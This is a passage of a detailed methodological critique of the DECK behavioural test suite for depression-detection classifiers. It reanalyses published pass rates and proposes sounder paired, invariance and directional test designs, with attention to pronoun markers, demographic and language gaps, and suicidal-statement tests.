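A more direct check is to compare each pass rate with the model's results on the same texts before the edit. The relevant figure is specificity for T3 to T5, which use only non-depressed texts, and recall for T6, which uses only depressed texts. Novikova and Shkaruta do not report either figure, but both can be calculated from the accuracy, the F1 and the class sizes. The counts below were calculated this way and do not appear in their paper.

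The TWSELFDIAG test set has 1,303 depressed and 1,173 non-depressed tweets, 2,476 in all. For RoBERTa the steps are:

1. An accuracy of 76.90% means 1,904 correct labels and 572 errors.
2. If TP is the number of depressed tweets that the model labels correctly, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 572). An F1 of 79.66% gives TP = 1,120.
3. The other 1,904 − 1,120 = 784 correct labels must belong to non-depressed tweets.

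RoBERTa's recall is therefore 1,120 / 1,303 = 85.96%, and its specificity is 784 / 1,173 = 66.84%. Their average is 76.40%, which matches the figure that Novikova and Shkaruta publish as AUC and that their code computes as balanced accuracy. The same check works for ALBERT but fails for BERT. The table leaves BERT out because its published accuracy does not correspond to a whole number of correctly classified tweets out of 2,476.

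| Correct labels | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,173 non-depressed tweets, unedited | 784 (66.84%) | 706 (60.19%) |
| after T3 ("they") | 811 (69.14%) | 706 (60.19%) |
| after T4 ("he") | 818 (69.74%) | 720 (61.38%) |
| after T5 ("she") | 823 (70.16%) | 728 (62.06%) |
| 1,303 depressed tweets, unedited | 1,120 (85.96%) | 1,063 (81.58%) |
| after T6 ("I") | 1,121 (86.03%) | 1,063 (81.58%) |

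The pass rates are almost the same as the specificity and recall on the unedited tweets. ALBERT's score does not change on T3 or T6. RoBERTa gets one more of the 1,303 depressed tweets right. BERT's results on the small TWPHMDEPR test set follow the same pattern. Its published scores imply that it got 27 of 28 non-depressed and 28 of 29 depressed tweets right before the edits, and its pass rates on T5 and T6 are exactly these fractions.

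RoBERTa's gains on T3 to T5 are the only real hint that first-person pronouns affect classification. Before the edits, it wrongly labelled 389 non-depressed tweets "depressed". Replacing all the first-person pronouns reduced these errors by a net 27 to 39, or 7% to 10%. One would expect a decrease if the model relied slightly on these pronouns.

Even this small effect cannot come from the frequency of "I" alone. T3, T4 and T5 remove the same words from the same tweets, so a model that only counted first-person pronouns would get the same score on all three. ALBERT gains nothing when "they" replaces "I" and 22 tweets when "she" does, so its whole gain depends on the replacement word. RoBERTa gains 27 tweets with "they" and 39 with "she".

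These are net figures, so a gain of 27 could mean that 27 tweets changed label, or that several hundred did and most of the changes cancelled out. The test also leaves a tweet unedited if it has no pronoun to replace, which may partly explain why a total stays the same. This problem is especially likely in T6, because many tweets mention no third person.

Other depression models may well depend more heavily on "I". *A BERT-Based Summarization approach for depression detection* (2024) scored the words in DAIC-WOZ, and "I" had the largest score among the words that its analysis links with depression. A behavioural test can show how the prediction would change if the word were different, which a word score of this kind doesn't show.

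### The interview model

RoBERTa trained on DAIC-WOZ is the least accurate model in the table, yet it passes more than 91% of the cases in T3, T4 and T5. By the same arithmetic, it labelled only about 440 of the 6,697 test utterances "depressed" and classified 94.05% of the non-depressed ones correctly, so it would pass most of these cases regardless of any change to the pronouns. The three pass rates are slightly below 94.05%, but the gap is hard to interpret. The rates do not correspond to whole numbers of the 4,703 non-depressed utterances, so the tests may have used a different set.

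The T6 result on interviews is harder to believe and is not usable as evidence. Novikova and Shkaruta give 91.96% in their main table and 100% in the appendix, and neither figure fits a model that recognised about 8% of depressed utterances before the edit. Reaching 91.96% on the same utterances would require the new pronouns to correct more than 1,600 of the model's errors, even though short answers such as "yes" contain no pronoun to replace. The main table may give a failure rate by mistake, since 91.96% is close to the 92.03% of depressed utterances that the model missed in the ordinary evaluation.

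### A paired design that would measure reliance

To measure how much a model relies on pronouns, the tester needs the model's output for each text before and after the edit, and should keep only the texts that the edit changes. The tester can then count how many labels change in each direction. The table gives two invented examples of how RoBERTa could have gone from 784 to 811 correct labels on T3.

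| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 27 | 150 |
| Right before, wrong after | 0 | 123 |
| Tweets whose label changed | 27 | 273 |
| Net gain | 27 | 27 |
| McNemar statistic | 27.0 | 2.7 |

McNemar's test compares how often predictions change in each direction. If the predicted label changes one way for *b* texts and the other way for *c*, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The pass rate is 69.14% in both case A and case B. In case A, removing "I" clearly shifts predictions towards "non-depressed". In case B, the edit changes predictions ten times as often, but the difference between the two directions could easily be chance.

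The design should also compare the softmax outputs for "depressed". With *p* and *t* as in the definitions of CheckList's tests, the average effect over *n* texts is:

(1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*t*(*xᵢ*)) − *p*(*xᵢ*)]

*CausaLM* (2020), a paper on explaining text classifiers, defines the effect of a concept in the same way, as the difference between a classifier's average output on altered and original texts. If a classifier uses the marker, the average difference should be negative when "I" becomes "they" and positive when "they" becomes "I". The tester should run both edits on texts of both classes. DECK edits each class in only one direction and never removes "I" from depressed texts, the edit most likely to change a correct answer if the classifier depends on pronouns.

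An edit can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the first person. For example, a model may react to the bad grammar in "They am late". One remedy is a control edit that disrupts the grammar just as much but leaves "I" alone, such as changing "you are" to "he are". The effect of the first-person pronouns is then the score change from the real edit minus the score change from the control. *RATE* (2024), which studies the models that score chatbot answers, addresses the same problem by rewriting a text twice, once to change an attribute and once to change it back. If the score does not return to its original value, the rewriting also altered something else.

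Changing "I can't sleep" to "they can't sleep" also changes who has the symptom. A model whose score falls after this edit may be responding to the change in meaning rather than to the number of first-person pronouns. *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (2023) describes a classifier that uses this kind of information. It bases its prediction on the numbers that a BERT-type network assigns to "I", "me", "my", "myself" and "mine", which vary with the surrounding words. To test frequency alone, a tester needs edits that change the number of pronouns but keep the meaning, such as shortening "I got up and I made tea" to "I got up and made tea".

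Researchers have used parts of this design to test other features. In *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on Reddit posts with and without the words most closely related to the topic. MentalBERT, a version of BERT further trained on mental-health posts, depended on those words, while removing them barely affected ordinary BERT. They also excluded every personal story without a first-person pronoun, so that a model could not identify the depressed stories just by checking for "I".

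Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, used word counts instead of edited texts. LIWC is a dictionary program that calculates what share of a person's words fall into categories such as "I" words or negative emotion. The researchers added these shares to existing models of speech and transcripts, then replaced each person's shares with somebody else's. On average, macro-F1 was 0.008 higher with the real shares than with the shuffled ones in one set-up and 0.001 lower in another, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All the categories were shuffled together, so the result does not isolate pronouns. It does show why the comparison is needed, because adding a meaningful feature to a model does not prove that the model uses its meaning.

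### How strong the marker is

A model that relied on "I" would be using a real but small difference. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13. *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language* (Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues, 2019) pooled data from six laboratories and 4,754 people and found a correlation of 0.10. Edwards and Holtzman also worked on the second study, so the two results are not fully independent. Pronoun use accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in depressive symptoms (the square of each correlation).

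The difference is somewhat larger in DAIC-WOZ, DECK's own interview data. Yeh and colleagues found that depressed participants used "I" more than non-depressed participants by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.68). If usage follows a bell curve in both groups, a random depressed participant would use "I" at a higher rate than a random non-depressed one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure is for whole interviews, which had a median length of about 1,300 words, and a single utterance or tweet has far fewer pronouns to count.

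Tackman and colleagues found the link for "I" and "me" but not for possessives, yet T3 to T5 also replace "my" and "mine". The link was also absent when people spoke or wrote about impersonal subjects, and many of the tweets in TWSELFDIAG must be about such subjects. It shrank considerably once they controlled for negative emotionality, a general tendency towards distress, so they regard "I" as a marker of general distress rather than depression in particular. A later experiment in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive* autobiographical narratives fits this reading, since the link between symptoms and "I" was stronger when people told a negative story than when they told a positive one.

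Social-media data show a much larger gap. *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025* (Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel, 2025) analysed posts by 312 Reddit users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 2,795 who had not. "I" and "me" made up 4.81% of the first group's words and 2.50% of the second's. Much of this difference may come from what people wrote about. The second group's most distinctive words included "wallet" and "cryptocurrency", and people who tell strangers about a diagnosis probably write about their own lives more than most. The verbs after "I" also differed, and "struggle", "suffer" and "cry" were typical of the depressed group. A model trained on such data could learn to give "I" far more weight than the clinical evidence justifies.

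*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) found more first-person pronouns in primary care visits with depressed patients, but the clinicians in those visits also used them more. A model given the whole transcript could therefore use the clinician's first-person pronouns as well as the patient's to detect depression.

Because the association is this weak, a large drop in the score when "they" replaces "I" would suggest that the model gives first-person pronouns too much weight, unless the edit also attributed the writer's symptom to someone else. T3 to T6 do not test for this, because they require a particular label but set no limit on how much the pronouns may contribute to it.

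### Groups in which the marker is missing

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook posts with PHQ-9 scores for 868 people in the United States. Half were Black and half White, and the two groups were similar in age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, but among Black participants, "I" use was not associated with severity. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' use did, so low variation doesn't explain the missing association.

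They also trained models to predict depression severity from the posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual severity for models based on word counts, LIWC categories and topics.

| Trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Predictions for Black participants were poor whichever group supplied the training data, even with models based on BERT. Topics that express worthlessness or self-criticism also correlated with depression severity only in White participants. The study covers one platform and two racial groups, and depression may show up in Black participants' language in ways that Rai and colleagues did not measure.

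These results suggest that a classifier that relies on "I" could make two kinds of error with Black writers. The pronoun would not help it recognise depression in them, and because they use "I" more overall, it could label more of the non-depressed ones "depressed". T3 to T6 would not detect either problem, because they pool everyone in the test set. A tester could run the paired design separately for each group, but only if the data record which group each writer belongs to. *From linguistic analyses to large language models* (2026), a review of 180 studies of language and depression, found that most did not adequately report their participants' demographic characteristics.

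The same review found that 64.2% of the samples were in English. The marker does not carry over reliably to other languages. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* found no link between first-person words and depressive symptoms in Turkish, where the verb ending usually makes a separate word for "I" unnecessary. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link in Korean, which also tends to drop pronouns, but all its participants had bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the contrast. Yeh and colleagues found no clear difference in three Chinese collections, but these were small, and their confidence intervals do not exclude an effect as large as the one in the English interviews. DECK is for English text only, and results from a translated version of T3 to T6 could not be interpreted without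 evidence that the marker exists in the new language.

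## Invariance tests: edits that should not change the prediction

DECK has two invariance tests that swap gendered pronouns. T1 replaces "he" with "she", and T2 replaces "she" with "he". A model passes if it gives the edited text the same label as the original. The models passed between 94.5% and 100% of the cases, but these figures probably overstate their stability, because the cases appear to include texts that the edit left unchanged.

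Novikova and Shkaruta reasoned that "he" and "she" are both third-person pronouns and that neither is a sign of depression. Any other word unrelated to depression would have worked, but they used pronouns to match their MFTs. According to a NoOverfitting Lab post about the project, the tests used texts from both classes.

### Pass rates and changed labels

| Trained on | Model | T1 pass rate | Labels changed | T2 pass rate | Labels changed |
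|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWSELFDIAG | ALBERT | 94.51% | 136 | 99.80% | 5 |
| TWSELFDIAG | BERT | 96.57% | 85 | 99.72% | 7 |
| TWSELFDIAG | RoBERTa | 96.73% | 81 | 99.64% | 9 |
| DAIC-WOZ | RoBERTa | 98.73% | 85 | 99.75% | 17 |
| TWPHMDEPR | all three | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The paper gives only the pass rates, so the counts are calculated on the assumption that every text in the test set was a case, which means 2,476 cases for TWSELFDIAG. The main results table supports this assumption by giving 2,476 as the number of cases. All six TWSELFDIAG pass rates also correspond to whole numbers of tweets out of 2,476, which is very unlikely to happen by chance because only about a quarter of two-decimal percentages do.

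The paper also gives two versions of the failure rule. In both, a case fails if the label changes, but in the second it also fails if the "predicted value" changes. Almost any edit changes the softmax output slightly, so nearly every edited tweet would have failed under the second rule, and the three models would have had nearly the same number of failures. Their counts range from 81 to 136 on T1, so the tests must have used the label.

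### The denominator problem

T1 leaves a tweet unchanged if it doesn't contain the word "he". The model then gives the same label to two identical texts and passes the test. CheckList's software drops such texts, but DECK seems to have kept them.

If *N* is the number of cases, *m* the number that the edit changed and *P* the pass rate, the failure rate among the edited texts is:

(1 − *P*) × *N* / *m*

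Novikova and Shkaruta do not report *m*. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 2,476 tweets contain "he". RoBERTa changed its label on 81 tweets, so its failure rate would be 81 / 200 = 40.5%, although its published pass rate is 96.73%. A model that changed its label on all 200 would still have a pass rate of 91.9%.

| If this many tweets contain "he" | RoBERTa fails | BERT fails | ALBERT fails |
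|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 200 | 40.5% | 42.5% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 16.2% | 17.0% | 27.2% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| 2,476 (all) | 3.3% | 3.4% | 5.5% |

The first row gives the lowest possible number of edited tweets, 136, because ALBERT changed its label on that many and could not have changed it on an unedited tweet. RoBERTa's failure rate on edited tweets is therefore between 3.3% and 59.6%. T2 is even less informative, since RoBERTa's nine label changes could have come from as few as nine edited tweets.

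The perfect scores on TWPHMDEPR may be based on very few cases, because that test set has only 57 tweets, all about diseases. If five of them contained "he", the model would have passed five real cases, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The interview model labels about 93% of utterances non-depressed, which weakens the evidence from its high pass rates, because a classifier that always gave the same label would pass every invariance test.

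### The difference between T1 and T2

Changing "he" to "she" altered 81 labels for RoBERTa and 136 for ALBERT, while the reverse change altered only 9 and 5. Novikova and Shkaruta do not explain this difference. More tweets may contain "he" than "she", or the models may react more strongly when "she" appears. The difference could also come from a coding error in which the replacement ignored word boundaries and turned "the" into "tshe", since many more English words contain the letters "he" than "she". Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but if it did, T1 mostly measured the effect of misspellings.

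The counts also don't show the direction of the changes. RoBERTa's 81 changes could all have been from "non-depressed" to "depressed", which would suggest gender bias, or they could have been split evenly between the two directions. The MFTs T4 and T5, which replace "I" with "he" and "she", give a rough indication. RoBERTa labelled five more non-depressed tweets correctly with "she" than with "he", ALBERT eight more and BERT two more. These net differences don't suggest that replacing a man with a woman makes the models much more likely to predict "depressed".

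Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that the models are robust to "certain gender-sensitive variations", but warn that this "does not necessarily mean the models are not gender-biased in general". The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because the denominator is missing and the tests change the gender of somebody the writer mentions. A biased depression classifier would more likely respond to the writer's own gender, which stays the same when "he" becomes "she" in "he never calls me back".

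### Building a sound invariance test

The tester has to choose an edit that cannot affect the correct answer, and a given edit will not suit every text. *EQUITRIAGE*, a 2026 audit of gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, left 22 case descriptions out of its gender comparison. They concerned pregnancy or conditions such as prostate disease, where changing the patient's gender would make no clinical sense. A tester making the same edit for a depression classifier would have to leave out posts about postnatal depression for the same reason.

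The edit also has to change everything that indicates the attribute. T1 changes only "he", so "he lost his keys" becomes "she lost his keys", which now seems to involve two people. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), another study of medical urgency ratings, used a language model to change pronouns, nouns such as "wife" and phrases such as "52-year-old male", while keeping the remaining text word for word. It also changed "28F", Reddit shorthand for the writer's own age and gender, to "28M". The same edit on depression posts would test for bias by the writer's gender.

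Next, the tester must confirm that the edit worked. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a swap that matches whole words and makes all replacements in one pass. Two separate passes would first turn "he" into "she" and then turn every "she" back into "he". The swap uses fixed rules based on the neighbouring words to choose whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", though these rules can fail in rare constructions. The tester can check the edit automatically by applying the swap twice, which should restore the original text, but this check can miss a wrong replacement that also reverses cleanly.

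A person then needs to read a sample of the edited texts, without seeing the model's predictions, and judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. Texts whose meaning has changed should be left out for every model, so that all models are tested on the same cases.

The failure rate should be calculated only over the texts that the edit changed. A useful report gives the number of these texts, the number of labels that changed in each direction and the results for each class. It should also give the number of original texts that the model labelled depressed, because if there are few, the edits have little chance of changing that label.

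Finally, the tester needs something to compare the failure rate with. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the large language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer in 14.9% of cases. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference of about seven questions was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

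Three baseline comparisons have been proposed: a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit being tested, an irrelevant sentence placed before the text, and repeated runs on the unedited text. Repeated runs matter for large language models, which can give different answers to the same question. A fine-tuned BERT classifier normally gives the same output for the same text, so its baseline has to come from harmless edits. Retraining it with several seeds would show whether the result holds for the method in general or only for one trained model.

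The comparison can also use the softmax output, which is more sensitive than the label. Let *t* be the edit under test and *h* a harmless edit of similar size. With *p* as the output for "depressed", a simple measure of the extra effect over *m* edited texts is:

(1/*m*) Σ ( |*p*(*t*(*xᵢ*)) − *p*(*xᵢ*)| − |*p*(*h*(*xᵢ*)) − *p*(*xᵢ*)| )

A value clearly above zero means that the edit affects the prediction more than ordinary rewording does. Yang and colleagues made the same comparison with a different measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and found that it detected real effects much better than counting changed labels did.

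The baseline can overturn published findings. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical questions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. However, the same method still found clear gender bias in models that predict people's occupations from short biographies.

A baseline helps to identify the cause of a failure, but the failure still counts. If DeepSeek-R1 changes its answer in 15% of cases when the patient's gender changes, those patients get different answers whether or not gender is the reason. Testers should use the raw failure rate to judge whether a model is dependable and the excess over the baseline to judge whether it is biased.

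### Typos, deletions and irrelevant words

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, tested 12 language models on damaged text. Six were general-purpose, including GPT-5.1, and six were specialised for mental health or medicine. In one task, the models classified Reddit posts as anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression or one of two forum names, SuicideWatch and offmychest. The benchmark has 18 kinds of edit, each at three strengths.

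| Level | Kinds of edit | Examples | Low, medium and high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 7 | deleted, swapped or repeated letters | 1%, 2%, 7% |
| Word | 7 | deleted words, misspellings, abbreviations | 2%, 6%, 20% |
| Sentence | 4 | irrelevant insertions, negation, altered punctuation | 1%, 5%, 20% (10% for insertions) |

Every model became less accurate as the edits grew stronger. Simpsybot, a counselling model, fell from 0.50 to 0.21, where random guessing among the five labels would score 0.20. Xiong and colleagues describe it as the least robust model on this task, but their ranking table lists it as third best on this task and last on a separate test of emotional support, so the two rows have probably been swapped.

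Some of these edits can change the correct answer, so the results do not strictly measure invariance. Negation can change it, and so can deleting words, since "I am not depressed, just tired" means something very different without "not". At high strength, random deletion removes each word with 20% probability. Typos are safer, but a 7% chance of deleting each letter still damages about 30% of five-letter words. Part of the lost accuracy must therefore come from lost information, and a human reader given the same text would also make more mistakes.

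Accuracy also misses label changes when as many predictions become wrong as become right. The benchmark would be more informative if it reported how many labels changed and separated the edits that keep the meaning from those that may not.

Marker, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment*, compared ordinary RoBERTa-large with a document-tuned version to test whether the tuning makes the model more robust. The tuned version had further training on more than a billion pairs of sentences so that texts with similar meanings get similar numerical representations. A simple statistical model then used each version's representations to predict people's scores on questionnaires, including the PHQ-9. One dataset had 120 people with about 85 texts each, and the other had 1,307 people with between five and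 six texts each.

They deleted words, added typos, replaced words with synonyms, and translated texts into another language and back. Both models got gradually worse as the damage increased, and in most cases neither was more robust. The ordinary model did slightly better when synonyms replaced a very large share of the words. According to the abstract, the document-tuned model "remained more accurate" on damaged text, but it was also more accurate to begin with. Across all the questionnaires, its correlation with the true scores was 0.472, against 0.416 for the ordinary model, in the smaller dataset and 0.572 against 0.561 in the larger one. For the PHQ-9 alone, the two models differed by less than 0.01 in both datasets.

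Marker and colleagues measured robustness by the correlation between predicted and true scores. That correlation would stay the same if typos raised everyone's predicted PHQ-9 score by three points, even though many people would then cross the screening threshold of 10. An invariance test would compare each person's prediction before and after the edit. The gradual decline also may not hold for single tweets, because averaging dozens of texts by the same person cancels out some of the noise.

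### The same text in English and Chinese

Translation is a much larger edit, but a model should still give a post the same severity rating in either language. Xu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* with GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which newer models have since overtaken. They machine-translated English social media posts into Chinese, used GPT-4.1 to check that the meaning matched, and inspected a sample by hand. Each model rated every post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression, with instructions in the post's language. Xu and Hu ran each post 30 times per language and took the most common rating.

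| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy in Chinese | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Posts underestimated only in Chinese | 43 | 46 |
| Posts underestimated only in English | 11 | 17 |
| Posts overestimated only in Chinese | 19 | 36 |
| Posts overestimated only in English | 38 | 36 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in both languages, but both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. General sensitivity to wording would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction, so a split of 43 to 11 is hard to attribute to noise. The effect is small in absolute terms, with the share of underestimates rising by about three percentage points across the roughly 1,000 posts that the published rates imply. Both models still overestimated severity on average in both languages, but the downward shift in Chinese was largest for moderate and severe cases,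 where underestimating matters most.

Xu and Hu repeated the test with a second translation program. For Qwen3, the imbalance held, with 33 posts underestimated only in Chinese and 10 only in English. For GPT-4o, it shrank to 24 against 15, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-4o's average rating was still lower in Chinese, so the choice of translation program probably explains only part of its shift.

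The researchers suggest that the models reflect attitudes to mental illness in the societies where each language is spoken. A simpler possible cause is that the two sets of instructions define the categories slightly differently. The English version lists "clear suicidal ideation" under severe depression. For severe depression, the Chinese version requires suicidal intent, a plan or recent self-harm, and it places mild suicidal thoughts without a clear plan or intent under moderate depression. A model that followed both sets of instructions could therefore rate the same post lower in Chinese. Retranslating the posts would not correct this, and neither would the researchers' other check, which removed the sentence assigning the model a role.

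Their second task is less open to that objection, since the model only has to decide whether a conversation stigmatises mental illness. GPT-4o recognised 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 recognised 54.7% and 44.1%. GPT-4o's gap is small enough that it could reflect variation between runs, since its recall in English had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across ten runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. Qwen3's gap of about ten points, which also appeared with the second translator, is stronger evidence that language itself can change a model's prediction.

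## Directional tests: adding a sentence that states or denies a symptom

The other 17 DECK tests, T7 to T23, are directional. Each adds a sentence about a PHQ-9 symptom to the end of a text and checks which way the classifier's output moves. Stating a symptom should not move the output away from depression, and denying one should not move it towards depression. Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that their models fail to recognise several symptoms, especially suicidal thoughts. One of their seven models did react very badly to statements of suicidal intent, but the broader conclusion is much less secure, because the pass rule is ambiguous and many of the results seem to have little to do with what the added sentences mean.

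### The sentences

The table gives one sentence from each test. A number in brackets shows how many wordings the test has, if more than one.

| PHQ-9 item | Group | States the symptom | Denies the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | cognitive | T7: "I don't feel like doing anything at all" | T8: "I love doing all my activities!" |
| Feeling down or hopeless | cognitive | T9 (3): "I feel down all the time" | T10: "I am full of energy and excitement all the time!" |
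| Sleep problems | somatic | T11 (4): "I have insomnia" | none |
| Tiredness | somatic | T12 (2): "I feel tired all the time" | T13: "I feel rested and full of energy" |
| Appetite problems | somatic | T14 (5): "I cannot stop eating" | T15: "I have no problems with my appetite" |
| Feeling like a failure | cognitive | T16 (3): "I feel like a failure" | T17: "I love making my family proud of me" |
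| Trouble concentrating | cognitive | T18: "I constantly struggle to focus" | T19 (3): "I do a good job staying focused" |
| Slowness or restlessness | somatic | T20 (4): "I have been very slow lately" | T21: "People say I keep a good pace" |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | suicidal | T22 (2): "I want to kill myself" | T23 (3): "I never think about hurting myself" |

The tests add a sentence to every text in the test set, whatever its label, so "I feel rested and full of energy" could follow a tweet about lying awake all night. Tests with several wordings of the added sentence have only one case per text, and the paper doesn't explain whether each text received one wording or all of them at once.

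Some of the denials do not clearly deny the symptom. T10 is meant to deny low mood but mostly describes energy, which is a different item. Somebody who loves making their family proud may still feel like a failure. One of the T23 sentences, "My family is happy I am alive", does not deny suicidal thoughts and could suggest that the writer survived an attempt, so a tester can hardly fault a model whose depression score rises after it.

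How Novikova and Shkaruta chose the symptom statements is a bigger problem. They ran candidate sentences through three of their own models and kept a sentence only if most of the models labelled it depressed, with a median confidence above 0.5. The second condition is redundant, because with two labels, a model labels a sentence depressed only when its output for that label is above 0.5. If two of the three models do so, the median is above 0.5 too.

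This screening removed the wordings that the models handled worst, although a behavioural test is supposed to find such failures. If two of the three models had missed "I can't see the point of anything", the screening would have dropped it from the suite and the failure would have gone unreported. The pass rates for symptom statements therefore probably overstate the models' performance.

According to the paper, the screening also reduced the number of tests from the planned 18 to 17. But the missing test is the one that denies sleep problems. The filter was meant to keep sentences that sound depressed, so it should not have been applied to a denial.

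### Two meanings of "prediction confidence"

With CheckList's margin of 0.1, a model fails the test if its "prediction confidence" falls by more than 0.1 when a symptom statement is added, or rises by more than 0.1 when a denial is added. In the paper's example, a model should give "My life sucks. I feel down all the time." a confidence of 0.7 but gives it 0.52, so it fails.

"Prediction confidence" could mean the softmax output for "depressed", written P(depressed) below, or the output for whichever label the model chose. In the paper's example the label is "depressed" throughout, so the two readings agree. They disagree on many texts that the model labels non-depressed:

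| Added sentence | P(depressed) | Output for the chosen label | Result if confidence means P(depressed) | Result if it means the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a symptom | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.70 → 0.55 | pass | fail |
| States a symptom | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.90 | fail | pass |
| Denies a symptom | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.90 | pass | fail |
| Denies a symptom | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.70 → 0.55 | fail | pass |

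In the first row, the model correctly treats the symptom as evidence of depression, but it fails under the second reading because its confidence in "non-depressed" has dropped. One of the two readings rewards the wrong behaviour whenever a text is labelled non-depressed both before and after the edit and its score moves by more than 0.1.

Novikova and Shkaruta probably meant P(depressed). They write that a model should keep the same confidence or move "towards being more depressed", which makes sense only under that reading. They also based their tests on CheckList, and the example code in its documentation specifies the label whose score the test should follow. However, their footnote defines confidence only as the output after softmax, which could be either number. The released code would show which one they used, but the paper mentions a GitHub repository without giving its address.

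An earlier blog post by NoOverfitting Lab describes a third rule. Symptom statements were added only to texts labelled depressed, and denials only to texts labelled non-depressed. The prediction was allowed to move only towards the text's label. The post mentions no margin, so even a tiny move the other way would presumably fail.

The published results cannot come from that version. On TWPHMDEPR, RoBERTa passes 71.93% of the T7 cases, which is 41 of the 57 tweets. Only 29 of those tweets are labelled depressed, and no whole number out of 29 gives 71.93%.

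### Suicidal statements and the BERT result

These are the average pass rates that Novikova and Shkaruta report, in per cent:

| Model | Cognitive (8 tests) | Somatic (7 tests) | Suicidal (2 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 66.46 | 69.63 | 65.91 |
| BERT | 67.39 | 68.75 | 56.49 |
| RoBERTa | 75.67 | 72.23 | 70.45 |

All three models do worst on the suicidal tests, and Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that none of them can reliably detect suicidality. The averages combine models trained on different datasets, though, and give each dataset equal weight, so a test set of 57 tweets counts as much as one of 2,476. Separating the datasets, with averages calculated from the appendix of the paper, gives a different impression:

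| Trained on | Model | Cognitive | Somatic | T22 (states suicidal thoughts) | T23 (denies them) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWSELFDIAG | ALBERT | 63.2 | 65.8 | 60.90 | 64.14 |
| TWSELFDIAG | BERT | 64.6 | 64.3 | 37.24 | 46.61 |
| TWSELFDIAG | RoBERTa | 72.6 | 71.4 | 73.02 | 66.11 |
| TWPHMDEPR | ALBERT | 69.7 | 73.4 | 78.95 | 59.65 |
| TWPHMDEPR | BERT | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.19 | 64.91 |
| TWPHMDEPR | RoBERTa | 67.8 | 71.4 | 77.19 | 61.40 |
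| DAIC-WOZ | RoBERTa | 86.7 | 73.9 | 78.11 | 66.84 |

BERT trained on TWSELFDIAG is the outlier, passing only 37.24% of cases when the added sentence is "I want to kill myself" or "I wish I were dead". Its pass rates for the other eight symptom statements range from 65.91% to 88.37%. The other six models average 69.0% on the two suicidal tests, slightly below their 71.7% on cognitive tests and 71.5% on somatic ones. The general finding about suicidality therefore depends heavily on one model and on two tests that use five sentences in total.

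BERT failed T22 on 1,554 of the 2,476 tweets, and the ambiguity about confidence cannot account for all of these failures. If confidence means P(depressed), it fell by more than 0.1 on all 1,554 tweets. If it means the output for the chosen label, some of the failures could be correct responses to tweets that BERT had labelled non-depressed, as in the first row of the table of readings. But BERT's published scores imply that it labelled at most about 1,200 tweets non-depressed, so at least 350 or so of the failures were on tweets it had labelled depressed. For those tweets, adding a sentence about wanting to die lowered P(depressed) by more than 0.1 on either reading.

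This is a serious fault, but BERT may still label the sentence itself depressed. Suppose a model gives a tweet a score of 0.9, the sentence on its own 0.6, and the two together 0.75. It fails the case even though it labels all three texts depressed. A model that roughly averages the evidence in a text would behave like this whenever the added sentence scores lower than the tweet. Both T22 sentences passed the screening, so at least two of the three screening models labelled each of them depressed. BERT may have been the model that disagreed, but the paper doesn't report individual votes.

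A high pass rate on T22 is even harder to interpret, because a model can pass by ignoring the added sentence. RoBERTa's 73.02% therefore does not show that it detects suicidal intent in 73% of tweets.

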